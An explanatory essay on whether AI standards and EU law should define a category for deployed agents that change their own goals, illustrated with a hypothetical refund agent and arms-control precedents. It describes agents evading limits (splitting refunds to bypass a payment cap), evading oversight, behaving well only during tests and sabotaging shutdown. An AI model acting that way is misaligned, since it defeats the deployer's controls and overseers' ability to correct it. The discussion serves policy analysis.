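# Should AI standards have a category for systems that change their own goals?

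## What it means for a deployed agent to change its own goals

The international vocabulary standard for artificial intelligence defines an autonomous system narrowly, as one that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". The standard is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), or ISO/IEC 22989. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards jointly, and companies, regulators and other standards committees take their terms from them.

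An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools to reach a goal, with little human involvement between steps. Companies use agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write software and process invoices. Some agents can also rewrite parts of themselves, such as the notes they keep between sessions or the instructions they start from. Specialists disagree about whether such rewriting ever amounts to changing a goal, and about whether standards and law should treat it as a deployment category, meaning a class of systems in use with duties attached to it.

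*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service among the most common uses of agents. The agent reads a query, searches a knowledge base, retrieves the order history, and then processes a refund or escalates the case. Suppose an online shop uses such an agent and has approved it for refunds of up to 100 euros. The agent's stated goal, meaning the outcome named in its instructions, is to settle refund requests under the shop's returns policy. Its scope, meaning the tasks, data, tools and people it may deal with, covers refund requests, the order records of the customers who make them, a payment service and the complaints desk. One company trained the underlying model, and a second, the provider, developed the agent and put it on the market. The shop is the deployer, the party that uses the agent.

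### Autonomy, heteronomy and the ladder of automation

The 2022 ISO/IEC standard defines heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy, as the characteristic of a system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". It defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. "Automated" means only that the entity functions without human intervention under specified conditions. An agent therefore need not be autonomous, and the refund agent counts as an agent from its first day, whether or not it can change its own goal.

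Continuous learning has a separate entry, which defines it as incremental training that takes place while a system is in operation. A fraud filter that retrains every night meets this definition, but its goal is still to detect fraud. An agent that writes itself a note for next time changes its later behaviour without training, so the definition doesn't cover it.

The definition of autonomy concerns a capability, so a system that could change its goal but never has would still qualify. None of the 35 entries under "terms related to AI" defines "goal", although the entries for agent, planning and task all depend on it. The definition of autonomy is also somewhat inconsistent with the entry for "AI system", which is defined as a system that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives". On a literal reading, a system that replaced those objectives with its own would stop being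 an AI system when it became autonomous.

Whether an agent that changes its own goals counts as autonomous depends mostly on what "oversight" means. A companion specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines "controller" to include an authorised human "or another external agent", so a monitoring program could presumably fill the role. Suppose the refund agent rewrites its own instructions every night and a manager skims the logs on Fridays. The agent is heteronomous if any monitoring counts as oversight, but autonomous if oversight means that somebody approves the particular change. The definition of autonomy supports either reading, and depending on which is chosen, the category could include almost no real systems or quite a large number.

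Clause 5.13 of the 2022 standard arranges the terms in ordered levels. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report, contains a table derived from that clause. The right-hand column below applies each level to the shop.

| Level | What the system does | The refund agent at that level |
|---|---|---|
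| No automation | The operator controls everything | A clerk reads the request and pays |
| Assistance | The system helps an operator | The agent drafts a reply and a clerk decides |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves under outside control | The agent checks order and return dates and a clerk does the rest |
| Conditional automation | The system performs a specific job steadily while someone stands ready to take over | The agent works through the queue while a clerk watches |
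| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission alone | The agent pays refunds up to 100 euros and passes on larger ones |
| Full automation | The system performs its entire mission alone | The agent settles every refund request |
| Autonomy | The system can change its goals or operating domain with nobody outside intervening, controlling or overseeing | The agent takes up some aim other than settling refunds, or some other line of business |

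All the levels from assistance to full automation are heteronomous. They measure how much of a fixed mission the system carries out alone. The shop could move its agent from high to full automation by raising its payment limit and requiring fewer handovers. Autonomy, the top level, concerns whether the mission stays fixed. Removing the humans does not make a system autonomous, since the ISO/IEC controllability specification places heteronomous systems on a spectrum that begins at "no external control".

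The Indian text uses "operating domain" where the 2022 definition uses "intended domain of use". This may be loose drafting, but the two phrases are not obviously equivalent, because an operating domain is usually a set of conditions, while an intended use is something a provider declares. The Bureau of Indian Standards also treats adaptability separately from the ladder. It says that learning systems can acquire entirely new functions over time, can deviate from their initial specification and are difficult to validate. A system could therefore be low on the ladder and still change a great deal.

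Outside this family of standards, "autonomy" mostly means what ISO/IEC calls automation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, describes it as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. The compendium includes a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation. Its top level, "full autonomy", means performing all tasks without oversight or control. The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system includes the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which Nannini and colleagues read as a range from agents that need human confirmation for every action to agents that need none. They use "full autonomy" for ISO/IEC's fifth level, full automation, and treat the capacity to modify one's own goals as science fiction.

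*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, shows how easily the senses of autonomy are confused. It cites the ISO/IEC definition as an example of autonomy in the sense of absent human oversight, leaving out the part about goals. It then reproduces the ladder as a scale of supervision that stops at full automation. The catalogue's own scale of autonomy also has six levels, the highest of which is for "autopoietic" systems, which modify their own components or replicate themselves. That is close to self-modification, in which an agent brings about a lasting change to its own weights, instructions, memory, tools or code. Self-modification and goal change overlap but are not the same. For example, an agent might rewrite its code to run faster and keep doing the same job.

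ISO/IEC is revising the vocabulary, but the draft of Amendment 1, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), leaves the definition of autonomy and clause 5.13 unchanged. It adds terms for generative AI, including "AI model", "foundation model", "large language model" and "prompt", and a short passage on alignment. Voting on the draft closed on 17 November 2025, and the catalogue entry lists March 2027 as the projected publication date. A second amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 2*, entered the work programme on 26 October 2025 with no public statement of its subject.

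### Where an agent holds its goal

An agent's goal depends on several parts of the system, so it can't be read from any one of them. These parts differ in who can change them and how long a change lasts.

The model weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. They encode general dispositions, such as following instructions or giving in to an insistent user, and nothing in them corresponds neatly to a limit of 100 euros. Only further training changes them. When the agent runs on another company's model, usually neither the shop nor the agent can access the weights. But if the model's developer retrains it on conversations that customers rated highly, the refund agent may become more willing to pay refunds, even though its instructions are the same.

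The system prompt, a layer above the weights, contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives as text at the start of every conversation. It normally states the goal and often the limit too. An agent with permission to edit the prompt could change the limit from 100 to 150. ISO/IEC notes in the draft amendment that the prompt is fixed in some systems and editable in others, so whether an agent can change its own goal this way depends on who has permission to edit the prompt.

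The conversation context is everything the model can see during a session, including the system prompt, the customer's messages, documents fetched from a database, and tool results. The model receives all of it as one body of text, so a customer's messages can compete with the shop's instructions. After forty messages from a furious customer, the agent might make satisfying that customer its goal, regardless of the returns policy. That influence ends with the session unless the agent has stored something.

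Persistent memory is a store, typically files or a database, that outlasts the session. Suppose that after the furious customer the agent records, "Asking for receipts causes complaints, so skip it." In later sessions the agent loads the note into its context and, because of that one incident, follows a policy no manager wrote, giving refunds without receipts even to customers who never complained.

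An agent's tools and their permissions bear on its goal indirectly, by determining what the agent can do. It matters a lot whether the 100-euro limit is only written in the prompt or is also enforced by the payment service. If the service enforces it, an agent can edit its prompt to say 150, but its payments above 100 euros will fail. However, an agent that can write code can also make new tools, such as a script that splits a 240-euro refund into three payments of 80 euros, each of which the payment service accepts. The Bureau of Indian Standards discusses a "supervisor", a technical function or a person that validates or approves a system's automated decisions, and warns that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example with machine-learning systems that have learned new behaviours.

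The edited prompt, the stored note and the new script are self-modification. The retraining is not, because the developer carried it out. The furious customer's effect on the agent during the conversation is not self-modification either, because it would not have lasted if the agent had not written it down.

### Four events that people call goal change

Much of the disagreement over whether agents change their goals comes from using one phrase for four different events.

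Every agent forms a new sub-goal whenever it works out an intermediate step. To decide on a refund for a missing parcel, the refund agent may first need the courier's delivery record, so getting that record briefly becomes its goal. Nannini and colleagues put task decomposition first among the features that distinguish agents from other AI systems, and ISO/IEC defines planning as composing a workflow of actions aimed at a specified goal. A rule that counted sub-goals as goal change would cover every agent on the market.

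An agent can also widen its scope, keeping its goal but extending the tasks, data, tools or people it deals with. For example, it might start to handle warranty claims or read customers' messages to other departments. Under the ISO/IEC definition, a change in the "intended domain of use" is enough for autonomy, even if the goal stays the same. A wider scope can also suddenly raise the legal stakes. If a customer-service agent starts to offer payment by instalments and assess who is likely to pay, it is assessing creditworthiness, which Nannini and colleagues class as a high-risk use under the AI Act. An ordinary customer-service agent mainly has to meet transparency duties and data-protection law.

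An agent's stated goal changes when a person or the agent itself edits the text of its instructions, for example from "settle refund requests under the returns policy" to "keep customers from leaving". If the shop makes this edit, it is managing its own software, but an edit the agent makes without anyone's approval is as close to the ISO/IEC definition as any change that could be found in a file.

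The pursued goal is what the agent's behaviour actually serves, and it can change while the instructions stay the same. The refund agent might come to favour whatever closes a case fastest, paying doubtful claims because a refusal leads to more messages. When the change is gradual, it is usually called goal drift. An observer has to infer the pursued goal from the agent's behaviour over many cases. Conversely, an agent may rewrite its instructions and behave as before.

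An agent can pursue a goal that differs from its stated one from the start, without any change having occurred. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people. The system learns to follow people around with its sensors because this earns the highest score, and so may miss critical events elsewhere. Its designers built that goal in without noticing. Showing that a goal has changed requires a baseline, a record of the agent's state and behaviour at the time of approval.

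The ISO/IEC definition uses the word "goal" for both an agent's written instructions and the aim it pursues in practice. When an agent edits its own prompt, an engineer can therefore cite the definition to argue that the agent changed its goal, while a sceptic can cite the same clause to argue that it didn't, because it did not deliberately replace its purpose.

### How a voluntary definition acquires legal force

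An ISO/IEC standard is voluntary by default. It gains force in stages, and in Europe those stages are fairly clear.

The European standards body CEN approved the ISO/IEC vocabulary, *Information technology* (2023), without modification on 26 June 2023. Under CEN's internal rules, standards organisations in 34 countries had until December 2023 to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. That obligation applies to the standards organisations, so it created no new duty for a company selling a refund agent in Spain.

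The European Commission asks CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to write harmonised standards, which turn a law's broad requirements into workable specifications. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 of the AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may choose another route, but it must then show with its own evidence that the system complies. The presumption is a considerable advantage in a conformity assessment, the check before release that a product meets the legal requirements, so nominally voluntary standards tend to become the normal way of obeying the law.

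The vocabulary is not one of the seven main draft standards that Nannini and colleagues list under the Commission's request for the AI Act, which cover subjects such as risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight. Its influence is indirect and comes when the drafters of another standard adopt its terms and definitions, as ISO/IEC did for the controllability specification. The definition of autonomy could matter for the draft on risk management, which, according to Nannini and colleagues, requires providers to take account of the system's level of autonomy when they identify risks. The refund agent has a lot of autonomy in the everyday sense, since it pays out money with no one watching, but it may have none in the ISO/IEC sense.

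ISO/IEC's description of autonomy currently imposes no duties, whereas a deployment category would. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* observes that classification systems often serve to impose different sets of minimum requirements, and the AI Act works this way. Providers of general-purpose models face its strong safety-engineering requirements only if their models are classed as having "systemic risk", and providers of systems only if theirs are "high-risk". "Agent" is not such a class. Nannini and colleagues call its absence from the Act and the draft standards a deliberate choice, made so that the law would not need a new definition each time system designs change. The Act deals with later changes through "substantial modification", an unplanned change after release that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, which is the use the provider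 says the system is for.

A standard that added a category for goal change would have to define which systems belong in it. It could include any system capable of changing its goals, as in the ISO/IEC definition. An assessor could then check before release whether an agent can edit its prompt, memory or tools, but the category would include many agents that never change their goals. If the category were limited to agents whose goals have changed, assessors could identify them only after deployment.

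## The view that no such system exists

The most direct objection to a category for goal change is that no system would belong in it. Nannini and colleagues take this view in a footnote. They warn against confusing full automation, the fifth level of the ISO/IEC ladder, with the capability of a "theoretical system" to modify its goals or intended domain of use without outside control. They call that capability "the domain of science fiction". The footnote only clarifies a term and contains no argument, but the car industry's standard on driving automation and a recent legal paper on agents both give reasons to accept the view.

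The car standard, usually called J3016, is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, and lists "autonomous" as a term to avoid. Researchers in robotics and AI originally used the word for systems able and authorized to make decisions independently. Its use then broadened until it meant the same as "automated", which obscured whether a vehicle depends on communication with anything outside it. SAE International also argues that autonomy means self-government in jurisprudence, and that even the most advanced driving systems do not govern themselves, because they "operate based on algorithms and otherwise obey the commands of users".

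A system can count as obedient here without obeying instantly. A car driving itself in a tight high-speed convoy may wait until it has left the convoy safely before handing back the wheel, because its designers built it that way. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, so one ISO committee has dropped "autonomous" as misleading while another reserves it for systems that change their own goals. Both committees would still agree that a driverless taxi is not autonomous.

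Reed, Austria and colleagues apply similar reasoning to agents in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026). They are lawyers at Queen Mary University of London, and Microsoft funded their work. They write that the user sets the goal, while the agent determines the means and adapts them as its information changes. They call the user's part "goal autonomy", which only the human has, and the agent's part "solution autonomy".

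Reed and colleagues don't think this makes agents safe. An agent may recruit untrustworthy sub-agents, put its user's aims above the interests of customers, or break free of constraints that hinder it. They cite a report in *The Times* of 22 July 2026, about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself, as an example of lawless behaviour. But none of this requires a new goal, since an agent that breaks a constraint that is in its way is, if anything, holding on to its existing goal too firmly.

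### The argument step by step

Put together, the case for an empty category runs roughly like this:

1. A goal is an outcome that somebody assigns. The online shop assigned its agent the goal of settling refund requests under the returns policy.
2. The agent chooses how to reach that outcome and may change its methods as often as it likes.
3. If its behaviour stops serving the outcome, there has been an error or an attack. Perhaps the agent misread the policy, or its developers rewarded the wrong thing, or an outsider planted instructions in an email that the agent read.
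4. If its behaviour still serves the outcome in some unexpected way, the agent has found new means.
5. In none of these cases has the agent given itself a goal. Developers can correct errors, security teams can block attacks, and permissions can limit means, so a separate category for goal change would add nothing.

This view explains the refund agent's misbehaviour surprisingly well. The note telling it to skip receipts is an error, a general rule based on one angry customer. Splitting a 240-euro refund into three payments is a new and unwelcome way of pursuing the same goal. If the agent pays doubtful claims to close cases faster, somebody probably measured it on speed. These descriptions also help an engineer, because each identifies something to repair, whereas "the agent changed its goal" doesn't.

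A weakness of this argument is that a sceptic can use it to explain away almost any apparent change of goal. Suppose the agent deletes "settle refund requests" from its instructions and writes "keep customers from leaving". The sceptic can call this a mistake about what the shop wanted, or a new means to the shop's larger aim of staying in business. The sceptic can nearly always find a larger aim, and so can describe even the most drastic edit as a choice of means.

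J3016 shows how the line between goals and means can move. SAE International normally excludes from the driving task any decisions about whether, when and where to go, because the user makes them. In a driverless delivery or ride-hailing fleet, however, the system may choose the timing, the route and even the destination, within purposes that a dispatcher has defined. The destination is the goal of the trip for someone in a private car, but for the fleet it is only a means of serving customers. So even if people assign a system's goals, it is unclear how much of the detail they have to assign.

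The footnote and the argument also rest on different kinds of claim. "Science fiction" is a claim about technology, which some future agent could prove wrong. The argument starts with a claim about the word "goal", which no agent could prove wrong, because if a goal is by definition what somebody assigned, an agent can depart from its goal but can't change it, however capable it becomes.

That may be a sensible way to talk about the stated goal, but it barely addresses the pursued goal, the one that the agent's behaviour serves. Reed and colleagues themselves note that an agent bought from an outside developer may tolerate particular risks very differently from its user, and that such differences are hard to identify or remedy. An agent like that arguably pursues something other than what its user assigned, even though nobody attacked it and it made no obvious mistake. Experiments are needed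 to find out whether pursued goals also shift during use.

Drafters of a goal-change category would also leave it empty if they copied how the car standard assigns levels. SAE International holds that no set of tests can conclusively verify a driving system's level, so manufacturers assign the level according to what they designed the system to do. A system designed for Level 5, which should cope wherever a typically skilled human driver can, stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it can't handle. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep still counts as the person ready to take over. This works tolerably for cars because manufacturers know what they designed. But no provider designs a refund agent to abandon refunds, so a goal-change category based on design intent would have no members even if agents in use were changing their goals.

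### Agents that go beyond their documented uses

Nannini and colleagues describe some agents that are hard to reconcile with the paper's own footnote. Under "emergent behavioural drift", they list agents that use tools in ways the provider did not anticipate, build up memory that gradually changes how they operate, combine their tools to go beyond their documented uses, or develop strategies to get around oversight.

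They trace the evasion of oversight to training. The text a model learns from contains many examples of people and organisations dodging oversight. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward, may then have rewarded the same behaviour. An agent trained this way might evade its overseers even when its system prompt forbids it. Nannini and colleagues write that the problem such drift poses for conformity assessment is "not a theoretical concern", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote's description of a "theoretical system".

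The ISO definition covers a change to the goal or to the intended domain of use. Suppose the refund agent combines its access to order records and the payment service and starts sending goodwill payments to customers who never asked for a refund. If nobody at the shop is watching, this looks a lot like a change to the agent's intended domain of use.

A defender of the footnote could answer that the agent has exceeded its intended domain without modifying it, just as a clerk who starts giving customers legal advice hasn't rewritten her job description. This is a natural reading for a lawyer, since under EU law the provider defines a system's intended purpose. But if only the provider can set the intended domain of use, no machine could ever modify it, and half of the ISO definition would describe something impossible. The drafters probably didn't intend that.

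The defender could also cite the oversight condition and say that real agents always have someone responsible for them. But Nannini and colleagues treat unwatched changes of scope as a present compliance problem. They worry most about drift that nobody can trace, and they conclude that high-risk agents with such drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

The two statements are consistent if "science fiction" means only an agent that deliberately gives itself a new purpose, but the footnote's wording implies that it also covers changes in scope, which makes them hard to reconcile. This inconsistency has little effect on the legal analysis in the rest of the paper, which depends on what agents do and not on whether they count as autonomous. It matters more to anyone citing the footnote as evidence that no system fits the ISO category.

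Part of the difficulty lies in the standards themselves. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for AI standards, circulated a proposal for a new technical specification, *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems*. The proposal acknowledges that some of the committee's documents use terms, such as "domain", without clear definitions or with meanings that vary between documents. It also lists "intended use", "intended domain of use" and "context of use" as terms that can mean the same thing. Other potentially confusing phrases it lists include "operational domain", "operating conditions" and "design envelope".

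A reader of the vocabulary standard therefore can't tell whether the refund agent's domain is refunds, customer service in general, or whatever its tools can reach. Goodwill payments fall outside the first of these but within the other two. A sceptic can fairly say that a phrase that confuses the standards committee is a poor basis for legal duties. But because the phrase is unclear, nobody can be confident that no system has ever modified its intended domain of use.

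### What an out-of-reach definition did in arms control

Keeping an empty category may do harm. In arms control, two governments have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that few if any weapons would qualify, and critics argue that these definitions had consequences.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's former definition, a weapon counted as autonomous only if, among other things, it could understand "higher level intent and direction". *Shifting definitions* (2018), a paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that this put such weapons beyond any foreseeable technology. The ministry could then state that it had no plans to develop or acquire them, which sounded restrained but placed no limit on the autonomy of the weapons it did develop. According to the group, the definition also left the UK unable to contribute much to the international debate.

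In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence also criticised the definition in *AI in the UK*. According to *Lords AI committee*, by the campaign group Article 36, the peers called it "clearly out of step" with definitions elsewhere and wanted it changed within eight months. Article 36 itself complained that the definition placed autonomous weapons in "the realm of science fiction", almost the phrase that Nannini and colleagues later used for goal change. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology, a trade publication, that the ministry had adopted a non-technical sense of "autonomous", related to free will. The United States, Norway and France looked instead at how far humans were involved.

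The government changed its position slowly. A 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note kept the old definition but added that it was "more useful" to treat autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed this as a subtle shift but noted that it was not a new definition. When asked about the peers' recommendation, the ministry replied that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons had not yet agreed on a definition. Lord Browne complained in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018) that waiting for the experts had become the government's policy.

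Later UK policy refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A witness quoted by the UK Parliament called this constructive, though nobody had yet worked out what it meant. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Clement-Jones said a second Lords committee had shown that a working definition could separate fully from partially autonomous systems.

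The UN expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has drafted a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems based on function. Its *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) characterises such a system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. This is nearly the reverse of the sceptical argument about agents, because the weapon counts as autonomous even though a human assigns its goal. The draft has no legal force. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference agreed in November 2026 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal status unsettled.

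The British precedent is a reason not to use the ISO definition as the threshold for any duty. The refund agent's provider could truthfully advertise it as "not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989" while the agent paid out money unsupervised. A buyer who understood the word in its everyday sense would take this as a promise of human supervision. The precedent is not a direct objection to Nannini or Reed and their colleagues, because the ministry used its unreachable definition in place of a workable one, while they want duties to apply to agents as they are now.

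China's test for weapons comes closer to the subject of goal change. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable ones five characteristics:

- lethality
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the operation once it has started
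- indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions and targets
- evolution, meaning that the device learns from its environment and expands its functions "in a degree exceeding human expectations"

China suggested that states could prohibit weapons that meet all five conditions, on the model of the existing ban on blinding laser weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) criticises this cumulative threshold as remarkably narrow. The threshold, which stayed the same through the 2025 talks, excludes a wide range of emerging weapons, including many that China is developing. A weapon that taught itself functions its makers never imagined would escape the ban if it had an off switch. "Evolution" alone is therefore never sufficient for a ban, and a weapon that met the other four conditions would be objectionable enough without it.

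In interviews quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post about a journal article, Chinese delegates denied that the definition was narrow, because rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight. This reasonable point applies to agents too, since a category that is empty when a committee drafts it may have members within a few years.

To be usable by then, the category would need criteria an inspector could apply. "Exceeding human expectations" doesn't specify whose expectations count or when anyone should have recorded them. China acknowledged part of this problem in 2022, when it encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the treaty's members that November, supports further talks but proposes no such criteria. It neither repeats nor withdraws the five-part test.

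## The view that goal change needs its own category or a ban

China's test for weapons did not specify whose expectations a machine would have to exceed. That question is easier to settle for a commercial agent, because somebody approved it to pursue a particular goal. The best argument for a separate category is that this approval covers a system with that goal, so a system that can replace the goal is no longer what the approver accepted, however well it has behaved so far.

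### Why good behaviour so far is weak evidence

Before the online shop approved its refund agent, it presumably tried the agent on sample cases and compared the decisions with its returns policy. The results help predict what the agent will do while it is trying to apply that policy, but they are much less useful for predicting what it would do if its goal became keeping customers from leaving. Six months of sensible refunds wouldn't help much with that prediction, because the agent made them all while pursuing the old goal.

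A change of method is less of a problem. If the agent starts checking the courier's records before the order date, the shop can still compare the agent's refunds with the policy, and a worse method will produce more wrong payments. But a new goal can make the shop's usual measurements misleading. An agent whose new goal was to keep customers would pay doubtful claims, so complaints would fall and satisfaction scores would rise, and a manager who watched only those figures would think the agent had improved.

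This argument works even if the sceptics are right that every apparent goal change is an error or a new choice of means. Suppose the agent that replaced "settle refund requests" with "keep customers from leaving" merely misunderstood what the shop wanted. The shop can still learn little from its tests about the agent it now has.

The argument goes too far when it treats an approval as void from the start because the agent could later change its goal. A clerk could start pursuing her own interests at any time, yet nobody concludes that this voids her employer's approval. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that an approval is incomplete if the agent can replace its goal but was tested only under its current one. The approver should either remove that ability or examine how the agent might use it.

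Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy group concerned with large-scale AI risks, comes close to this position. His *NIST RFI Response* (2026) advises the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on securing AI agents. He describes a "synthetic insider threat", in which an agent with legitimate access pursues the wrong objectives through steps that are each permitted. He would treat an agent's steady accumulation of credentials, stored state and knowledge of the organisation as a warning sign, even if no action has set off an alert. He also warns that a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

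Some of his evidence concerns a different problem. For example, he cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged shutdown mechanisms 79 times out of 100. That is alarming, but a model can resist shutdown even if its goals haven't changed.

### Goals, code and capabilities

Several groups want special restrictions on agents that can alter or extend themselves. Most of their proposals concern the code an agent writes or the capabilities it gains, and few mention its goals.

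Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue for something close to a ban in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They sort agents into five levels by how much the model controls. A "simple processor" only produces text, such as a draft reply to a customer. A "router" chooses between paths the developers set, such as refunding or escalating. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a tool and its settings, such as the payment service and an amount. A "multi-step agent" also decides which steps to take and when to stop. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

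Mitchell and colleagues argue that at the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes its own code can create security breaches the developers never foresaw, and might override a guardrail. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would offset these risks. They warn against ceding control by describing a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error. They collected published claims about agents and sorted them by values such as safety and privacy, so their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement rather than a measurement.

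Their scale does not depend on goals. The sample code for the top level takes the user's request, writes a program to fulfil it and runs the program, so a person still supplies the goal. The refund agent would reach this level by writing a script to split a 240-euro refund into three payments, even though its goal would still be to settle refunds. It could also acquire a new goal from a note in its own memory while staying at the fourth level and never writing any code.

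The paper's table and text also define full autonomy slightly differently. The table puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, which would include ordinary coding assistants. The text limits full autonomy to systems that do this "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to an isolated test environment might not qualify.

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* lists self-modification by name under loss of control. Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published the profile in February 2026 as an extension of NIST's general framework for managing AI risk. Speeki's *Mapping your AI risk landscape* lists self-proliferation, scheming and reward hacking among the profile's other loss-of-control entries. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the self-modification entry as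 covering models that learn to "autonomously spread and adapt", which combines copying oneself with changing oneself.

The profile treats self-modification as a risk to assess, and assigns its heavier duties by level of autonomy. Its levels run from L0, where a human has direct control, to L5, where the user only observes. PPC Land reports that agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and role-based permissions. Under the profile, organisations should also scale their controls with the degree of agency rather than treat autonomy as something a system either has or lacks. The profile therefore gives a reason to take self-modification seriously, but it hardly endorses a yes-or-no category.

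*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a post on Stanford Law School's site, criticises the profile for recommending controls that assume a fixed scope while acknowledging that agents' scopes expand and contract. The post promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls, but the criticism matters for any category based on the ISO/IEC definition, which also covers changes to the intended domain of use. An agent whose scope changes with each task might enter and leave the category several times a day.

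Mallah's submission to NIST does not propose a goal-change category either. He would base the depth of an agent's assessment on how autonomous it is, how much authority it has, how much harm it could cause and the environment it works in. A research assistant that can only read documents would get a much lighter assessment than a group of agents that can make payments. He also wants permissions that expire by default, and a cap on how many other agents an agent can start without new human authorisation. He would treat an advanced agent as untrusted until someone has verified it. But he notes that hostile or ambiguous input can transform an agent's behaviour without changing its code, so checking only the code would miss some changes of goal.

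Calls for international red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, mostly concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The statement would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves unless people expressly agree to it and help carry it out. Read literally, this covers a refund agent that tidies its own prompt and becomes faster, but it doesn't obviously cover one that replaces its goal without getting better at anything.

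The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, warns that meaningful human control will become increasingly difficult. Its examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation. Fast Company South Africa (2025), reporting on the campaign, also gives the example of systems that autonomously pursue goals "that can't be reliably constrained", but an agent could have such goals from the start without ever changing them. The campaigners want developers to prove in advance, with independent verification, that their systems won't cross the lines. The World Economic Forum (2025) includes self-replication in a list of possible red lines, but stresses that listing a line does not mean advocating it.

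These proposals provide considerable support for restricting self-copying, self-improvement and unrestricted code-writing, but the case for a category specific to goal change depends mainly on the argument about approval.

### Changing itself and building a successor

Many of the recent demands concern recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) describes as using AI models to design and build the next, more capable generation with little human intervention. This differs from the refund agent editing its own prompt. The agent changes a system already in use, and the next customer may deal with the altered version before anyone at the shop has looked at it. When an AI helps build a successor, the developer can test the new model before releasing it, and the old model may stay unchanged.

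The two can overlap, for instance if an agent in use retrains its own weights. The IDAIS red line covers both, because its definition of replication or improvement includes creating new systems of similar or greater ability. An AI system that does research may also have some freedom over its aims. Fortune reports that OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions. If people have set the research programme, choosing a question is still only choosing a sub-goal, but the distinction between goals and sub-goals means less as the system chooses more of the programme.

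In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. He asked governments for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. On 21 September, OpenAI then published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes international technical standards under US leadership.

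Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reports three areas that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI does autonomously inside a company
- how people should oversee automated research, including which processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common severity levels

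OpenAI said that these standards would not be licences, mandatory reviews before release or approval requirements. Each government would decide whether to put them into law. They would focus on frontier models, the most capable ones, so the shop's refund agent would probably be unaffected unless it ran on one. Even then, the duties would fall mainly on the model's developer. A goal-change category could still borrow the idea of a trigger for immediate review. It could also borrow from the incident reports, since an OpenAI official told Axios that the company wants them to cover both testing and real-world use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address*).

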